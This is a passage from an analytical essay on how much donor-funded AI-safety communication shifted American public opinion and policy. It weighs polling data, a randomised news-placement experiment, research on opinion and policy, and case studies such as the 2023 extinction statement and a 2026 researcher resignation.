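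None of these questions is about extinction, but YouGov has asked about it directly. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and in mid-2025 the figure was 43%. The second poll was taken just before AI in Context's first video and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, so it can't measure the effect of either. The two polls do suggest that two years of earlier videos, podcasts and articles hadn't made this fear more common.

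Public opinion on AI may have started to shift again. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, about a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans than before thought AI was moving too fast, and many more expected it to harm the environment and schools. Young adults accounted for much of the increase in concern about the environment and schools.

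### Support for regulation and its low priority

Support for regulating AI was already high before most of the recent campaigns began. In September 2024, 72% of Americans told YouGov they wanted more regulation of the AI industry. A year later, 80% told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Public Citizen (2026) quotes both figures in a memo that argues for regulation, but the polls it chose don't seem unrepresentative. Gallup itself reports majorities for government regulation and for testing by independent experts.

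In October 2026, 66% of Americans polled by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since Navigator asked the same question in December 2025. It was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

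A campaign to persuade Americans that AI needs rules is therefore addressing people who mostly agree and who tend to prefer compulsory rules. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for compulsory rules and chose the wording, but the gap is probably too large for the wording alone to explain.

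Most voters call AI regulation urgent when asked about it, but few adults name technology as the country's most important problem. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). That same month, Gallup asked 1,001 adults to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting answers. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology", while 26% named the government or poor leadership and 15% named the cost of living (Gallup, 2026).

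People can easily agree that an issue is urgent when a pollster brings it up. Gallup's question instead has them weigh all problems against each other, as voters do in an election and committees do when they plan their year. Gallup's technology category stayed at or below 1% from November 2025 to July 2026, and Gallup's running table also shows 1% for August and September. The category will miss people who answered "jobs" and were thinking of AI, but there can't have been many, because only 1% named unemployment or jobs in May.

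Gallup usually interviews people in the first half of the month, so its September figure covers only the start of the surge. Evidence from October suggests AI still wasn't competing with the main issues. The share of Americans naming inflation as their top issue reached a new high (YouGov (2026), *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities for the midterm elections (Saad (2026), *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Navigator Research found that more people wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

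When Punchbowl News surveyed senior congressional staff in April 2026, only 6% put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). A legislator whose staff believe this can vote against a popular AI bill without much fear of losing their seat.

### How much of the change did donors pay for?

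The timing suggests that funded communication didn't have a large effect on how worried Americans are about AI. The 14-point jump in worry in Pew's surveys came before most of the known grants. At that point Tarbell was still small, Rational Animations had received less than a third of its money, and AI in Context didn't exist. The share of Americans who were worried stayed the same afterwards, while funding grew.

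The open letter and the extinction statement are the communication efforts most likely to have affected public opinion in 2023. Both came from philanthropically funded groups and made headlines. But millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time that winter and spring. All of this happened between the same two Pew polls, so Pew's surveys can't separate the effects.

The 2026 rise is easier to judge because it involves so many people. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the eight-point increase in Gallup's harm figure represents almost 22 million people. If 3% of those who take in a message change their view, as in the middle case of the cost estimates for a typical video, 720 million people would have had to take one in to produce that increase. Even at the 10% that survey experiments might suggest, it would take 216 million people, or four-fifths of American adults.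 AI in Context's first two videos together had 11.6 million views by the end of 2025, and many of those viewers weren't American.

This calculation leaves out people who heard about AI from a viewer or from a politician who had read a Tarbell fellow's article. It also assumes that opinion would have stayed the same without any warnings. Concern about a new technology can fade as people get used to it, and Gallup's harm figure fell until 2025. Funded warnings may have prevented a larger fall. But if they had that much effect, they should have led more people to fear extinction, the donors' main concern, and responses to YouGov's question on extinction show no sign of this.

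Fear for jobs is a more convincing explanation for 2026. The share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (TechSpot's *Pew survey*). In Gallup's data, adults under 30 had the largest rises in job fears (13 points) and in the belief that AI does more harm than good (11 points). This is consistent with job worries making people more negative about AI, though a bad opinion of AI could also make people more pessimistic about jobs.

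Personal experience with AI doesn't seem to reassure people. Americans mostly use chatbots for search and work, and about one in ten use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), yet more of them expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. In Gallup's surveys, the share who feel at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, while opinion of AI got worse. Navigator Research found that even the heaviest users want more regulation. Using AI might itself cause concern. In 2025, 61% of young adults told Pew that AI could harm people's ability to think creatively, a view that students who have stopped writing their own essays could reach without seeing a video about it.

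Data centres have turned AI into a local issue. Seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, and 48% of Americans strongly oppose it, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% of voters supported banning local data centres, but only 38% did when they could choose standards for AI instead. So about a third of the people who wanted a ban may have objected more to the lack of rules for the AI industry than to the data centres themselves.

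Incidents and statements by insiders probably explain the surge in September, but they can't explain the changes that pollsters had recorded earlier. Their advantage is that they can reach many people. Coxon's posts about his resignation reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). That is about 11 times the number of views AI in Context's first video had by the end of 2025, though reading a post takes far less time than watching a long video.

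Most of the change in American opinion since 2022 would therefore probably have happened without the grants. A funder could get better evidence from campaigns that begin in only some places. FLI launched Protect What's Human in five states, so a pollster could compare changes in opinion there with changes in similar states that didn't get the ads. The comparison would be better if FLI chose its next states at random.

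### What happened when researchers randomised the news

Donors who fund journalism hope to influence which issues the public thinks about, more than its opinions on them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found early evidence of this agenda-setting effect when they interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters considered important matched the issues in the news almost perfectly. But editors also try to cover what readers already care about, so the match doesn't show whether the news shaped voters' priorities or followed them.

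Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White solved this problem in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017). They spent five years working with 48 American outlets, most of them small, and got them to do something newsrooms almost never do, which was to let chance decide when a story ran. Each experiment went like this:

1. The researchers picked one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate.
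2. Between two and five outlets volunteered to publish stories on one subject within that area. The researchers had to approve the subject.
3. The researchers found two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news about it.
4. They flipped a coin to decide in which of the two weeks the stories would run.
5. They counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

A coin toss alone decided which week had the stories, so the average difference between the weeks over 35 experiments measures the stories' effect. The weeks with stories had 13,166 more posts. That is 62.7% of a normal day's posts, but spread over a week, so discussion grew by about a tenth. The balance of opinion in those posts also moved about two points towards the position the articles took. Men and women, Democrats and Republicans, and people in different regions responded similarly.

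This is encouraging for funders of journalism, since a few small outlets affected a national conversation. If three outlets each spent $20,000, the most Tarbell gives for a single reporting project, each extra post would cost about $4.60. If they each spent $5,000, it would cost a little over $1. But it isn't obvious what a post is worth, because the experiment didn't test whether the people posting ranked the issue higher among their concerns or whether any official noticed.

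The result may not apply to AI in late 2026 either. The researchers avoided weeks with big news, and three more articles would add much less to a subject that the press already covers heavily. This is a reason to pay for reporting in quiet periods, or on parts of the subject that other reporters neglect, such as whether a new safety law works. The experiment also tested groups of outlets rather than single articles, which is a reason to support several outlets that cover the same subject at about the same time.

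Coordination of this kind is awkward for a donor who has promised editorial independence. King and his colleagues approved the subjects and chose the dates, and they needed years to gain the outlets' trust. An AI safety funder who did the same would strengthen critics' claim that donors plant stories. The outlets could organise it themselves, as newsrooms often do for large investigations, and a funder could pay for the editor who runs the collaboration.

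### Does public opinion affect policy?

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion influences policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the views of ordinary Americans have almost no independent influence on federal policy. Paul Burstein found that opinion does influence policy, and more so when the public cares about the issue.

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated the preferences of people with middle incomes and of people at the 90th percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also scored how many powerful interest groups were for or against each change. Their model was, in simplified form:

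chance of adoption = a + b₁ × (middle-income support) + b₂ × (affluent support) + b₃ × (interest groups' position)

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so a coefficient shows how much the chance of adoption changes between the lowest and highest possible support.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income Americans | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent Americans | 0.81 | 0.76 |
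| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Everyone appears to have influence in the first column. In the second, the apparent influence of people with middle incomes disappears, because they got what they wanted mostly when affluent people wanted it too.

Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people agree so often that it is hard to tell whose opinion mattered. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side of about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent won 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that if both groups rank proposals similarly, a government that listened only to the affluent would still give the middle much of what it wants. In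 *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir showed that the original study's method could miss real influence by the middle, and noted that its full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

Gilens and Page answered that getting your way because richer people agree with you is democracy by coincidence, and that close disagreements, such as 52% against 48%, are weak evidence of who has power. Both answers are reasonable, but the 53–47 split makes it hard to believe that ordinary people's opinions have no influence. Even if they have none, a campaign that persuades everyone equally will also persuade the affluent.

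Burstein reviewed 30 earlier studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Opinion had some effect on policy in about three-quarters of the cases they examined. The effect was greater for salient issues, and it remained when the studies accounted for interest groups and elites. But in 2006 Burstein warned that such estimates were too high, because researchers need polls and pollsters mostly ask about issues the public already cares about. Congress deals with many more issues that pollsters have never asked about.

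The two sides agree more about AI than their general conclusions suggest. Gilens and Page's findings imply that 66% support for more regulation wouldn't count for much, and Burstein's imply the same as long as hardly anyone considers AI the top problem. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time.

If Burstein is right, a funder should try to make voters care more about AI, so that legislators fear the consequences of ignoring them. If Gilens and Page are right, it would be better to win over organised groups such as unions, churches and business associations. The affluent people in Gilens and Page's data are well-paid professionals, not the owners of AI companies, so the study doesn't show that a few AI billionaires will get what they want.

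### The extinction statement and the UK summit

General findings like these can't show whether a particular message led to a particular decision. To judge that, it helps to know whether the message came first, whether officials cited it, and whether the decision would have happened anyway. The third is the hardest to establish and usually matters most.

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. Eight days later, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that the country would host the first global summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament that September. Sunak quoted it in a speech about AI's risks less than a week before the summit opened at Bletchley Park in November. So the statement easily passes the first two tests.

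But the British government was already moving in this direction before the statement. In April it had announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on something after Brexit. Britain would probably have held some kind of AI summit without the statement, but it might have focused less on catastrophic risks.

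Even a modest effect would have been good value, because a one-sentence statement with a list of signatures costs almost nothing compared with a video campaign. But the statement influenced officials directly, because of who had signed it, and voters played little part. Its effect is therefore weak evidence for spending on mass audiences. It is also hard to repeat, since a second statement from the same people would be less surprising.

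### The 2025 Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition had been less solid than that vote suggests. A day earlier, the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had still been discussing a five-year version. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and once the provision was clearly going to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it.

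Before the vote, AI safety groups campaigned against the provision, along with child safety organisations, unions and musicians. But 40 state attorneys general had also objected in May, and 17 Republican governors did so in June. These officials stood to lose their own power to regulate, and would have objected even if no one had funded public communication about AI.

Blackburn said she wanted to protect children, creators and conservatives from tech companies. She represents Tennessee, which has a large music industry and a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Extinction risk played no visible part, so the case better supports building broad coalitions around concrete harms than explaining existential risk. It also fits Leicht's argument that the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine.

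Public opinion probably helped by making the vote politically safe. A year later, only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to stop states from making AI rules. Half accepted state rules as a stopgap until there is a federal law, and 20% wanted states to keep that power permanently. But the vote blocked only one way to override state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge them in court.

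### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026 and warned about unsafe development and about underestimating what AI can do (MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)). Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger's reply made the warning much harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's complaint.

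Political activity followed, but it isn't clear how much of it Coxon caused. In early October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety, and a small group in favor of restrictions stood outside with signs. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

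Sanders and Casar would probably have introduced something like this bill without the surge, though it may have affected when they did so and how many people heard about it. A bill that creates a federal department usually takes longer than a few weeks to write. Sanders had also been campaigning on AI for some time, and in December 2025 had called for a national moratorium on new data centres. New York's RAISE Act was already law when the surge began.

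The bill hasn't passed. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. How his colleagues respond may be a better test of the surge's effect than anything that happened in September. If they support the narrower ban and cite Coxon or their constituents' calls, that will be stronger evidence that the surge contributed, but if they mostly talk about jobs and electricity bills, the rival causes will be the more likely explanation.

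Either way, Coxon was an employee, not a grantee, and his posts needed no advertising budget. An insider's resignation would be worthless as a warning if donors had paid for it, but they can pay for related work, such as legal advice for people thinking of speaking out, and for reporters who understand what a resigning researcher is talking about.
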